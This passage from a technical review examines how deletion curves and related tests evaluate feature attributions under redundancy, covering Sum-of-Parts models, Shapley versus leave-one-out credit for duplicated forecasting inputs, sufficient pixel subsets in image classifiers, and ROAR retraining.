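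So the order may have varied between datasets, and on CosmoGrid perhaps between SOP and the methods it was compared with. The published description doesn't make this clear. The README for the code of *Sum-of-Parts (SOP) Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists a demonstration of insertion and deletion for ImageNet, but only of accuracy and purity for CosmoGrid. Until the order is known, the CosmoGrid deletion scores are not evidence about whether SOP's groups compensate for one another.

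### Compensation or averaging?

You et al. plot SOP's average deletion curves and note that its performance stays relatively high as its groups lose features, which gives it a worse deletion score. They attribute this to training, which encourages the selector to choose highly predictive groups, so several groups can supply what another has lost. They also argue more generally that the deletion test was designed to compare explanations of one fixed model, and that when each explanation comes with its own model, it gives better scores to models that depend on a few features, however faithful their explanations are.

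They illustrate this with a photograph of several flowers. One model uses only the flower in the upper left corner, so its probability for "flower" falls to 0 when that flower is removed. Another averages its predictions over different parts of the image, so removing its most important flower lowers the probability only slightly. The second model's explanation can be just as faithful, because it can give that flower a small score to match the small drop.

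The example supports the general argument, as does the comparison of the broad and narrow linear models above. But it illustrates averaging rather than redundancy. If each of four flowers contributes a quarter of the output, removing one reduces the output by a quarter, whereas the output of a redundant model would fall by less.

Like the additive model above, SOP can still look redundant on a plot of probabilities, because it averages logits before converting them to probabilities. Suppose it gives two groups a weight of 0.5 each, and each group produces a logit of 8 for the right class. An emptied group produces a logit of 0, and the logit for every other class is always 0.

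| Working groups | Logit of the right class | Probability with 2 classes | Probability with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Neither group compensates for the other, yet the same averaging produces a slow curve with two classes and a fast one with 1,000.

Groups can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when a prediction needs several of them together. DebugML, a blog that explains the 2023 version of SOP, shows a photograph of a goldfish in which the group with the largest weight, 0.3398, predicted "hen". Two groups containing most of the fish's body predicted "goldfish" with weights of 0.185 and 0.1554, for a total of 0.3404. Among these three groups, "goldfish" wins by 0.0006, and removing either of the fish groups would change the prediction to "hen".

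The 2023 paper also explained weak deletion scores differently. When You and colleagues removed pixels one by one according to SOP's combined scores, SOP ranked fourth out of seven methods on ImageNet. They pointed out that SOP isn't guaranteed to select all the evidence for a prediction. Evidence outside the selected groups can therefore remain in the image after the highest-scoring pixels are removed. This explanation involves redundancy between the selected groups and the rest of the image, whereas the later one involves redundancy among the selected groups.

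### How well the results fit

You et al. call compensation a conjecture when they discuss CosmoGrid and MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They don't report removing groups both separately and together, a comparison that could reveal compensation. The shrinking test is poorly suited to detecting it because the test damages every group at once, leaving no intact group to take over.

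The scores don't fit the compensation explanation either. SOP has the best deletion score of the 15 methods on ImageNet and the worst of the 12 on MultiRC, even though it uses up to 20 groups and one attention head for both. If having many groups were enough to produce a slow curve, SOP should have had one on ImageNet too.

SOP's deletion curve on ImageNet falls quickly. Its score, the area under the curve, is 0.109 on a scale where the intact output counts as 1. A falling curve with that area can stay above half its starting height for at most 22% of the axis. Removing one patch at a time, instead of 10% of the image, lowers the score to 0.014 and the limit to 3%. The remark that SOP keeps relatively high performance can't describe these curves.

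The 0.014 also raises doubts about how You and colleagues calculated the scores. If every wrong prediction counted as 1, the average could not be lower than the error rate, which is about 0.10 for the backbone on intact images. They must have left out this penalty in the finer-grained test or applied it differently from how they describe it.

Compensation would be more likely on CosmoGrid. You et al. used four attention heads there and observed that more heads produce more diverse groups. Diverse groups can compensate for one another better than near-copies can. But the CosmoGrid scores include the unexplained matches. SOP did worst on MultiRC, where it had only one head. MultiRC also has two classes, so simple averaging could keep the probability high, as in the table above.

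A poor ranking within the groups could have the same effect. If the attention scores put unimportant words first, removing those words would change little, and the curve would fall slowly because the explanation is wrong. You et al. say that the deletion score can be bad however faithful the explanation is, and this may well be true for the group weights. But the shrinking test orders features by attention, which is the part of SOP without a guarantee.

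### Removing groups separately and together

SOP adds up its groups' predictions, which limits how one whole group can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose an experimenter fixes the groups and their weights, then removes all of group A's patches from the image. If group B shares no patches with A, its prediction stays the same, so the logit loss from removing both groups is the sum of the two separate losses. If A and B share patches, removing either group also removes part of the other. The separate losses then count some of the same loss twice, and their sum is usually larger than the joint loss. Redundancy requires the joint loss to be larger than the sum. With fixed groups and weights, this can happen only if removing patches sometimes raises a group's logit.

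Any real compensation must therefore come mostly from the selector changing the weights or the generator choosing new groups. The selector could change the weights because it calculates them from the backbone's representation of each masked image. In the example with two groups, it might respond to the loss of A by moving all the weight to B. The logit would then stay at 8 after either group was removed and fall to 0 only after both were. You et al. don't say whether they recalculated the weights as the groups shrank.

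A direct test would use a trained SOP model with five groups and remove every combination of groups from each image. There are 31 combinations, and each takes at most five runs of the backbone, so the test would need only modest compute. The experimenter would have to remove the patches from the image itself, because otherwise they could still affect the prediction through another group. The experimenter would also have to record the logit of the original class, because converting logits to probabilities could hide a drop.

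The experimenter would then run the test three times, once with the groups and weights fixed, once with only the weights free to change, and once with both free. If joint losses exceed the sums of the separate losses only when the weights can change, the selector is compensating for missing groups. If the excess appears only when SOP can also choose new groups, the backup evidence was outside the original selection, as the 2023 paper suggested. If the joint losses equal those sums in all three runs, SOP is averaging, like the model in the flower example.

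Testing the broader claim about models that rely on few features requires a different experiment. You et al. could run ordinary deletion on SOP models with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups, using the same backbone, images and order of removal for each. If their claim explains SOP's results, the curve should fall more slowly with more groups, at least up to five, where accuracy levels off.

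## Forecasting models with duplicated inputs

A slow deletion curve for Sum-of-Parts could come from the model or from a poor ranking of the patches. Redundancy in the model can also cause a poor ranking. If two inputs carry the same signal, a method that tests them one at a time finds only a small loss from removing each, so it ranks both too low and deletes them late. Duplicated inputs are common in forecasting. For example, an electricity model may use both the temperature and a heating measure calculated from it.

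### A test with two copies of one signal

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of crediting duplicated inputs. It treats each variable at each time step as a separate feature, so 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables give 336 features. To remove a feature, the researchers replace it with the variable's average in the training data, which they call mean masking. They then measure the forecast's squared error.

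Leave-one-out removes one feature from the full input and records how much the error rises. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the error may not rise at all if the remaining features carry the same information.

TempShap estimates Shapley values instead. It starts with all features masked, restores them one at a time in random order, and records how much each one reduces the error. It then repeats the process in the reverse order and averages the results over many such pairs of orderings. When two features are copies of each other, whichever is restored first gets most of the credit.

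Zhao and colleagues built a known redundancy into artificial data. Two variables were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target, and six more were pure noise. The joint value of the pair is the rise in error when both copies are removed. The table shows the share of this value that each method assigned to the pair, with the standard deviation over ten runs. The last column shows what leave-one-out should give for the best possible linear forecaster, calculated as 1/(1 + r) for copies with correlation r.

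| Correlation of the copies | TempShap | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 | 51% |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 | 83% |

Leave-one-out misses about half of the pair's value when correlation is high. At low correlation, the two methods' results are too close and too variable to tell apart.

Leave-one-out gives a pair of duplicated inputs only half the credit because the error is squared. Suppose the copies are identical and the forecaster averages them. Masking one halves the forecast, which leaves an error half the size of the signal and a squared error of 0.25. Masking both gives a squared error of 1. Leave-one-out therefore credits each copy with 0.25, for a total of 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, restoring the first copy reduces the squared error by 0.75 and restoring the second reduces it by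 0.25, so each copy averages 0.5 and the pair gets full credit.

Leave-one-out would give each copy exactly zero credit if the forecaster could switch entirely to the remaining one, as the OR model above does. Averaging the copies also brings each one's leave-one-out credit close to zero when there are many. With ten copies, each gets 0.01 from leave-one-out but has a Shapley value of 0.10.

However, Shapley credit depends on how features are defined. When Zhao and colleagues treated each whole variable as a single feature and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the pair received 347% of its joint value, split unevenly between the copies. The Shapley values of all features must add up to the total, but a pair's share need not match the loss from removing that pair. Removing a variable's whole history while its near-copy remains also produces an off-distribution input.

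### What the missing credit does to the curve

One example is a forecaster with three inputs: A1 and A2, which are identical copies of one signal, and B, an independent signal. Both signals have mean 0 and variance 1. The forecast is 0.5·A1 + 0.5·A2 + 0.6·B, and it is always right when no input is masked.

B is removed first under leave-one-out, which scores the inputs at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.36, and last under Shapley values, which are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.36. The table gives the average squared error, with performance in brackets, scaled so that the full input is 1 and the fully masked input is 0.

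| Inputs removed | Leave-one-out order: B, A1, A2 | Shapley order: A1, A2, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 1 | 0.36 (0.74) | 0.25 (0.82) |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.55) | 1.00 (0.26) |
| 3 | 1.36 (0) | 1.36 (0) |
| Deletion score | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The forecaster is the same in both columns, so the slower fall under leave-one-out comes entirely from the ranking. The Shapley order does worse on the first step, because removing one copy lowers performance less than removing B does, but it makes up for this on the second step. Zhao and colleagues accept that Shapley rankings are not the best deletion orders in general.

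More copies make the problem worse. With ten copies of A, leave-one-out would rank B above all of them even if B contributed only 0.02, and an experimenter could remove many minor inputs like B before removing any copy of A. The curve would stay nearly flat for a long stretch, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that the forecaster can do without most of its input.

### Twenty-seven comparisons on real data

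Zhao and colleagues then tested the rankings on three datasets: weather measurements from Jena, readings from an electrical transformer (ETTh1), and daily exchange rates. On each, they trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), a small Transformer network, and DLinear (a linear forecaster). Every model took in 24 time steps and predicted the next 24. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs.

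They ranked the features on 24 test windows, then removed them from 24 other windows in steps of 10%, using mean masking. They scored each curve by its weighted slope. If Uⱼ is the performance after step j, on the same scale from 1 to 0 as above, then

S = (U₀ − U₁) + 0.8·(U₁ − U₂) + 0.8²·(U₂ − U₃) + …

A higher score is better because early drops in performance count for more. With ten steps, the score is 1 if the model loses all its performance in the first step, 0.45 if performance declines steadily, and 0.13 if the model loses it all in the last step.

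The table gives average scores. The unsigned version of TempShap ignores whether a feature reduced or increased the error. PAX-TS is an older method that measures how much small local changes to the input affect the forecast.

| Dataset and model | TempShap | TempShap, unsigned | PAX-TS | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena, LSTM | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Jena, Transformer | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
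| Jena, DLinear | 1.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1, LSTM | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ETTh1, Transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1, DLinear | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Exchange rates, LSTM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Exchange rates, Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Exchange rates, DLinear | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

TempShap beat leave-one-out in 26 of the 27 runs and PAX-TS in 24. Zhao and colleagues used sign tests to calculate how likely results at least this lopsided would be if each run were a coin flip. The probability is below one in a million for leave-one-out and below one in ten thousand for PAX-TS. These figures overstate the evidence somewhat, since three training runs on the same dataset are not independent. But TempShap also had a higher average than leave-one-out in all nine combinations. By chance, one of the two methods would lead in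 all nine only about once in 256 times. TempShap's average was higher than that of PAX-TS in eight of the nine.

The methods nearly tie on ETTh1. The target is an electrical transformer's oil temperature, and past oil temperature dominates the forecast. Any reasonable ranking puts that variable first, and the order of the rest matters little. Zhao and colleagues also say that redundancy is rare in this dataset.

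The evidence that redundancy explains TempShap's advantage elsewhere is weaker. The unsigned version also averages over many subsets, yet it beat leave-one-out in only 16 runs and PAX-TS in only 14. Much of the gain therefore depends on the signs. Zhao and colleagues say they have demonstrated the redundancy mechanism only on the artificial data.

### How a forecaster can do worse than with no input

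Several scores in the table are above 1, which is possible only if performance falls below the fully masked level at some point. A feature has a negative Shapley value if, on average, restoring it makes the forecast worse. A signed ranking puts such features last, so they stay in the input after the features that offset their effect are removed.

If we change the forecast in the example to 2·A1 − A2 + 0.6·B, it is still always right, because A1 and A2 are copies of A and so 2·A1 − A2 equals A. The Shapley values are now 2 for A1, −1 for A2 and 0.36 for B. Leave-one-out gives A2 a positive score of 1, since removing it from the full input raises the error. It therefore ranks the features in the same order as the unsigned Shapley values.

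| Inputs removed | Error, signed order: A1, B, A2 | Error, unsigned order: A1, A2, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Weighted slope | 1.74 | 1.35 |

Once A1 is removed, A2 pushes the forecast in the wrong direction, and the error is about three times as high as with no input. The signed order removes A2 last, which improves its score. Part of a high weighted slope can therefore reflect the error that the remaining features cause, rather than the contribution of the removed features.

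The advantage also depends on mean masking. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with the same rankings but filled each gap with a value estimated from the remaining features. TempShap then beat leave-one-out in only 11 of the 27 runs and PAX-TS in 3, and the unsigned version had the highest median score. Zhao and colleagues leave the explanation open, but one likely reason is that a surviving copy can be used to reconstruct the removed one.

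### The case for giving duplicates no credit

Someone choosing which sensors to keep has good reason to give a duplicate a score of zero. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) illustrate this with a chain in which X1 determines X2 and X2 determines X3, each with some noise, and X3 determines the target. X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known, but the Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, because X1 and X2 can each help when added before X3. They replace the average over orders with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1.

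Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, build the same idea into a score between 0 and 1. For each variable, they pick a small neighbourhood of variables that are strongly related to it. Let H be the mutual information between the neighbourhood and the model's output, and U the information that the variable adds once the neighbourhood is known. Then

MCIR = 2U / (2U + H).

An exact duplicate adds nothing to a neighbourhood that contains its copy, so U and the score are both 0. A variable with no related neighbours scores 1 if it carries any information, however little.

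The original feature can also lose its credit. In one of Sengupta and colleagues' examples, the output is X1 + 0.5·X3 plus noise with variance 0.25, and X2 is an imperfect copy of X1. Their formula gives X1 a score of 0.45 relative to X2 when the correlation between them is 0.9, and 0.13 when it is 0.98. If the two are perfect copies and each is in the other's neighbourhood, both score 0. They note that keeping one requires either an asymmetric rule, such as comparing X2 with X1 but not the reverse, or outside knowledge about which is the original.

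Experiments with MCIR show that a method can be better at identifying the variables that matter without ranking them better for deletion. In a simulation of household electricity use, four variables drove consumption and others were stand-ins correlated with them. MCIR placed 83% of the true drivers in its top four on average, compared with 38% for a Shapley-based method that gave two thirds of its credit to the stand-ins. Yet deleting variables in the Shapley-based order made the model's performance fall slightly faster, with an average area above the curve of 0.68 against 0.66 for MCIR, a gap well within the variation between runs. Leave-one-out with retraining gave the stand-ins less than 1% of the credit but scored only 0.48.

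MCIR produced the slowest fall in performance of four methods in all five Norwegian regions when tested on real electricity demand, with 28 inputs that included many overlapping measures of past demand and weather. In the first region, its deletion-curve area was 1.70, compared with 1.79 or 1.80 for the others. MCIR did better when Sengupta and colleagues removed internal features of an image classifier, where it had the best deletion score of four methods, 0.887 against 0.912 for the runner-up.

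### The case for treating duplicates alike

A third view is that equal inputs should get equal scores, whatever those scores are. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) include this requirement in a reliability index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, arguing that an explanation should not arbitrarily favour one of two features with the same information. Shapley values and leave-one-out both meet the requirement in the example with A1, A2 and B, but an asymmetric version of MCIR does not.

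The index deletes the duplicate's score from the explanation, merges the two features in the input, explains the merged input, and measures the distance between the two explanations. Reliability is 1 / (1 + distance). In the example, the Shapley value of A1 is 0.50 before the merger and 1 after it, so an equal split of the credit counts as unreliable. To count as reliable, the original explanation must already give A1 the full credit that the merged feature would get.

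For exact duplicates, MCIR can't both treat the copies alike and keep A1's score unchanged when A2 is merged into it. If each copy is in the other's neighbourhood, MCIR treats them alike, but A1's score rises from 0 to 1 after the merger. If only A2 is compared with its duplicate, A1 keeps its score of 1, but the copies are treated differently. In the reliability paper, Sengupta and colleagues report a distance of zero for MCIR on all three datasets in their main comparison, but they set this value by construction, so it is not an experimental result. They also point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score but gives the user no information.

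Applied to the original forecaster, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the rules give these removal orders:

| Rule | Scores for A1, A2, B | Removal order | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.25, 0.25, 0.36 | B, A1, A2 | 0.60 |
| Shapley | 0.50, 0.50, 0.36 | A1, A2, B | 0.53 |
| MCIR, each copy compared with the other | 0, 0, 1 | B, A1, A2 | 0.60 |
| MCIR, only A2 compared with A1 | 1, 0, 1 | A1 and B tied, then A2 | 0.60 or 0.62 |
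| Equal scores for duplicates | any equal pair | A1 and A2 together, before or after B | 0.53 or 0.60 |
| Full credit for each copy | 1, 1, 0.36 | A1, A2, B | 0.53 |

Giving both copies full credit counts the same signal twice, but it produces the same curve as the Shapley values because the curve depends only on the order in which features are removed. The asymmetric version of MCIR is the most useful for someone who wants to drop a redundant sensor, since it identifies A2 as redundant. But if the tie puts A1 first, it gets the worst possible deletion score for this forecaster, because A2 is removed last and half of the main signal stays in the input until then.

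## Image classifiers that need only a small part of the image

In the forecasting examples, the shape of the curve depended heavily on the removal order. Researchers can avoid relying on an attribution by searching for the smallest part of an input that keeps the model's answer the same. With image classifiers, these searches often leave only a few per cent of the pixels, in patterns that people can't recognise.

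### Removing the least important pixels first

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied networks trained on two collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, with ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and larger images. On CIFAR-10 they used a method called backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted.
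2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers that confidence least.
3. Repeat until the image is blank.

The search replaces each removed pixel with the average over all images. Unlike an ordinary deletion test, it ranks the pixels again at every step, so a pixel that becomes important once its substitutes are gone can still be in the remnant, the pixels left at the end.

An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion runs of the network, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose 100 pixels to mask at a time. This faster search can leave more pixels than necessary, but they ran the network on each remaining set to confirm that it was sufficient.

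The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary, intact images.

| Network and dataset | Intact images | Share of pixels kept | Kept by the search | Kept at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 5% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 5% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 10% | 73.9% | 0.75% |
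| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 10% | 45.1% | 0.28% |

The CIFAR-10 networks were 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on the remaining pixels than on the intact images. They needed only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels on average, or about 22 to 26, to reach 99% confidence. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an ImageNet image to reach 90% confidence, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. ResNet-50 needed more. With 20% of the pixels, its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 76.1% on intact images.

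These results are best cases. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, and the search looks for one that preserves the network's original answer, whether right or wrong. Matching the original accuracy therefore means that the search usually succeeded, not that the network can recognise objects from any 5% of an image.

The position of the remnant is weaker evidence than its size, because other pixels might also have been enough for the network. On ImageNet, the remnants often lay outside the object, covering the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, and the sky for a traffic light. They were also concentrated along the image borders, from which Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But their supplementary tests show that the position depends on the search. ResNet20's remnants clustered along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images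 until Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, which moved them towards the centre. The faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, while the slower one did not.

### Do the remnants contain real evidence?

Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from the same kind of partial images. The participants were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People who see intact images are right about 94% of the time. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

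This comparison favours the network, because the search chose the pixels for it and not for people. Other networks did little better than people. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on them, ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and VGG16 scored 27.5%. The remnants therefore look meaningless partly because they are tailored to one network.

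Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on remnants, and these networks classified the remnants of unseen images almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole images. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical signal and that the original networks were not simply overconfident on strange inputs. The result rules out pure noise, but the search also used the original network's prediction to choose the pixels in each test image, so the choice of pixels may carry information about that prediction.

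The results with pairs of networks fit this explanation. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% when trained and tested on whole images, but 94.9% on remnants chosen by ResNet18. ResNet18 falls from 95.2% on whole images to 92.5% on remnants chosen by ResNet20. In both cases, accuracy on the remnants is close to the whole-image accuracy of the network that chose them, as one would expect if the remnants convey that network's predictions.

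Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times the chance level. Small samples of pixels therefore contain a good deal of real evidence, but it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the images rather than the selection. Retraining also does not show that the original network relied on the remaining pixels when it had the whole image.

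### Images with several sufficient regions

An image may contain several small parts that are each enough for a classifier to keep its prediction. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for finding them in *What made you do this?*, which the overinterpretation study later used. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when all other features are masked. After finding one subset, they mask it and search the remaining features for another, and they repeat this until the remaining features can no longer reach the threshold.

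This procedure can distinguish the OR and AND models above. With a threshold of 0.7, it finds two subsets in the OR model (x1 alone and x2 alone) but only one in the AND model (x1 and x2 together). Carter, Mueller and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that take the maximum or minimum over separate groups. In trained networks, they usually found one subset per DNA sequence and one or two per beer review. One review contained three separate sets of words that each predicted a good rating for aroma.

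Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted sufficient regions in 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a VGG network. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for sufficient regions, meaning minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the other patches were blacked out. In 80% of the images, they found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, about 20% of the area.

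They used two kinds of search. One tried combinations of the ten patches that an attribution ranked highest. The other, beam search, built up regions one patch at a time, keeping the best 3 or 15 candidates at each step. The table shows the share of images in which they found two to five sufficient regions.

| Search | No shared patches | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ten patches | 11% | 13% |
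| Beam search, 3 candidates | 13% | 26% |
| Beam search, 15 candidates | 18% | 31% |

The first column is better evidence of redundancy, because when two regions overlap, the patch they share might be essential to both. In that column, at least 18% of the images have two or more sufficient regions that share no patches. The true share could be higher, since the wider searches found more.

Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 separate regions per image and a most common number of 2 for the widest search. These figures can't be right if 79% of the images have exactly one region, as the same paper reports. Their statement that images tend to have several explanations fits the first two figures but not the 79%.

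Even two separate sufficient regions don't prove redundancy as defined above. If extra pixels never lowered the output, removing either region would reduce the confidence by at most 10%, because the other would still be there. But Shitole and colleagues don't report how much the confidence falls when both are removed. The method of Carter, Mueller and colleagues comes closer to showing redundancy, because it continues until masking all the subsets together takes the output below the threshold.

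Knowing about several regions helps people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues drew structured attention graphs, which show up to three sufficient regions and how much confidence falls as patches are removed from each. Participants then guessed which of two partly covered images would get the higher confidence. They averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 with the graphs, but only 5.3 or 5.4 with ordinary heatmaps. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so a single heatmap did not help.

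A sufficient region can also expose a mistake. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, examined a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket". Two regions containing part of the racket each produced that label with a confidence of about 0.23. Part of the player's shorts also produced it, with a confidence of 0.25. A search that stopped after the first region could have missed the shorts.

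### Removing patches at random

Removing parts of an image at random measures how well a network performs on an arbitrary part, rather than on the most favourable part that a search would find. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches and blacked out some of them. With half the patches removed at random, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, was still 70% accurate. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, fell to 0.1%, chance level. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, was 81.7% accurate on intact images, 75.5% with half the patches missing and 37% with 90% missing.

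Naseer and colleagues also removed parts of either the foreground or the background, using another network's attention to separate them. DeiT-B had 68.1% accuracy after losing half of one, as measured by that attention, and 71.3% after losing half of the other, but the labels don't make clear which is which. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for random removal, because half of the foreground information can lie in as little as 10% of the pixels.

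Black areas and changes of scale can make ResNet-50 fail even when no part of the scene is missing, which may explain its collapse. In another of their tests, they shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 image. The whole scene was still visible, yet ResNet-50 scored only 5.4%, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S. ResNet-50 also scored 45.1% on the remnants above, with 90% of the pixels masked, so it doesn't always need most of the image.

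The transformers' advantage persisted when Naseer and colleagues shifted the grid of removed squares or removed single pixels, so it doesn't come only from the match between the squares and the patches that transformers use internally. The advantage shrank considerably when they removed very large squares. Training, as well as the type of network, can make the curve flatter. *MixPro* (2023) reports that DeiT-S, with the same architecture, was more accurate at every level of patch removal after training with a new data-augmentation method.

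### What an unchanged answer means

Kelly and Chockler (2025) distinguish sufficient from necessary sets of pixels in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A set is sufficient if the network gives the same label when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking only that set changes the label. Each feature is sufficient but not necessary in a model that computes "x1 OR x2", and necessary but not sufficient in one that computes "x1 AND x2". A small sufficient set therefore doesn't determine the shape of the deletion curve, which also depends on whether other parts of the image can replace that set.

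Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also change the prediction. Kelly and Chockler found that a ResNet-50 labelled both a photograph and a small part of it "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph to that part changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The model's output for the original label can therefore fall and then recover as pixels are removed.

Newer models show similar interactions. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searched for the image regions that influenced eight foundation models, including CLIP, which matches images with text. It found that interactions between regions became more complex as the models and their training data grew. For some images that a model misclassified, showing it only a small region produced the correct answer, so the rest of the image must have caused the error. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which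 didn't involve removing pixels, reports that four foundation models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were less interpretable to people than an ordinary supervised transformer of similar size.

Pixels that a network doesn't need to produce its label may still affect its confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. A very small set of pixels was enough to keep that label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set, which was both sufficient and necessary, raised the confidence to 0.76. Adding more pixels then lowered the confidence, which matched the original 0.60 only once the set covered 82% of the image.

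## Retraining ResNet-50 after removing up to 90% of the pixels

ResNet-50's performance collapsed when Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of each photograph. The cause could have been the missing information or the unfamiliar black squares. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these two effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training new networks on photographs with pixels already removed, so that the alterations were no longer unfamiliar. They called the test Remove and Retrain (ROAR).

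### The experiment

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet and two smaller collections of photographs, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They followed the same steps for each way of ranking the pixels.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the intact photographs and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
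3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Repeat step 3 five times and average the results.

The experiment covered 18 pixel rankings. Each ranking also went through the reverse test, Keep and Retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Together, the two tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

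The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks when the pixels were removed in random order.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| 10% | 72.65% | 60.11% | 80.66% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 55.65% | 78.30% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 51.10% | 75.80% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 46.45% | 72.98% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |

A ResNet-50 retrained on ImageNet images with 90% of their pixels removed keeps 83% of its original accuracy. The original network classifies only 0.5% of such images correctly. Accuracy falls most on Birdsnap, perhaps because similar species differ only in small details, or because it has the fewest training images.

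With every pixel removed, accuracy on ImageNet has to fall to about 0.1%, so more than four fifths of the total drop comes from removing the last tenth of the pixels. The redundant dog classifier had the same late drop. Hooker and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from correlations between pixels.

On all three datasets, removing the first 10% of pixels lowers accuracy more than removing the next 20%. This is surprising, since losing one scattered pixel in ten should destroy very little information when neighbouring pixels are nearly the same colour. Part of the early drop probably comes from networks learning less well from speckled images, so retrained accuracy likely understates how much information is left.

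### What the 63-point gap means

The retrained curve estimates how much information about the label a ResNet-50 can learn to use from the remaining pixels. The original network's curve shows how well that network performs on damaged inputs without retraining. Neither curve directly measures how much the original network relied on the removed pixels.

If a removed feature has a duplicate, a retrained model can switch to it. The retrained curve then stays flat even if the original model relied entirely on the removed copy. The fixed model's curve can instead overstate the importance of the removed pixels, because thousands of grey dots may lower a network's accuracy even if they cover pixels that it didn't need.

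Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) objected early on, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, that ROAR's retraining can make a model use parts of the input it had previously ignored. Hooker and colleagues accept that they evaluate a different network from the one that produced the attribution. They argue that if retrained accuracy drops, the original network very probably used the removed pixels. If accuracy holds, either those pixels were not useful to the network or other pixels carry the same information.

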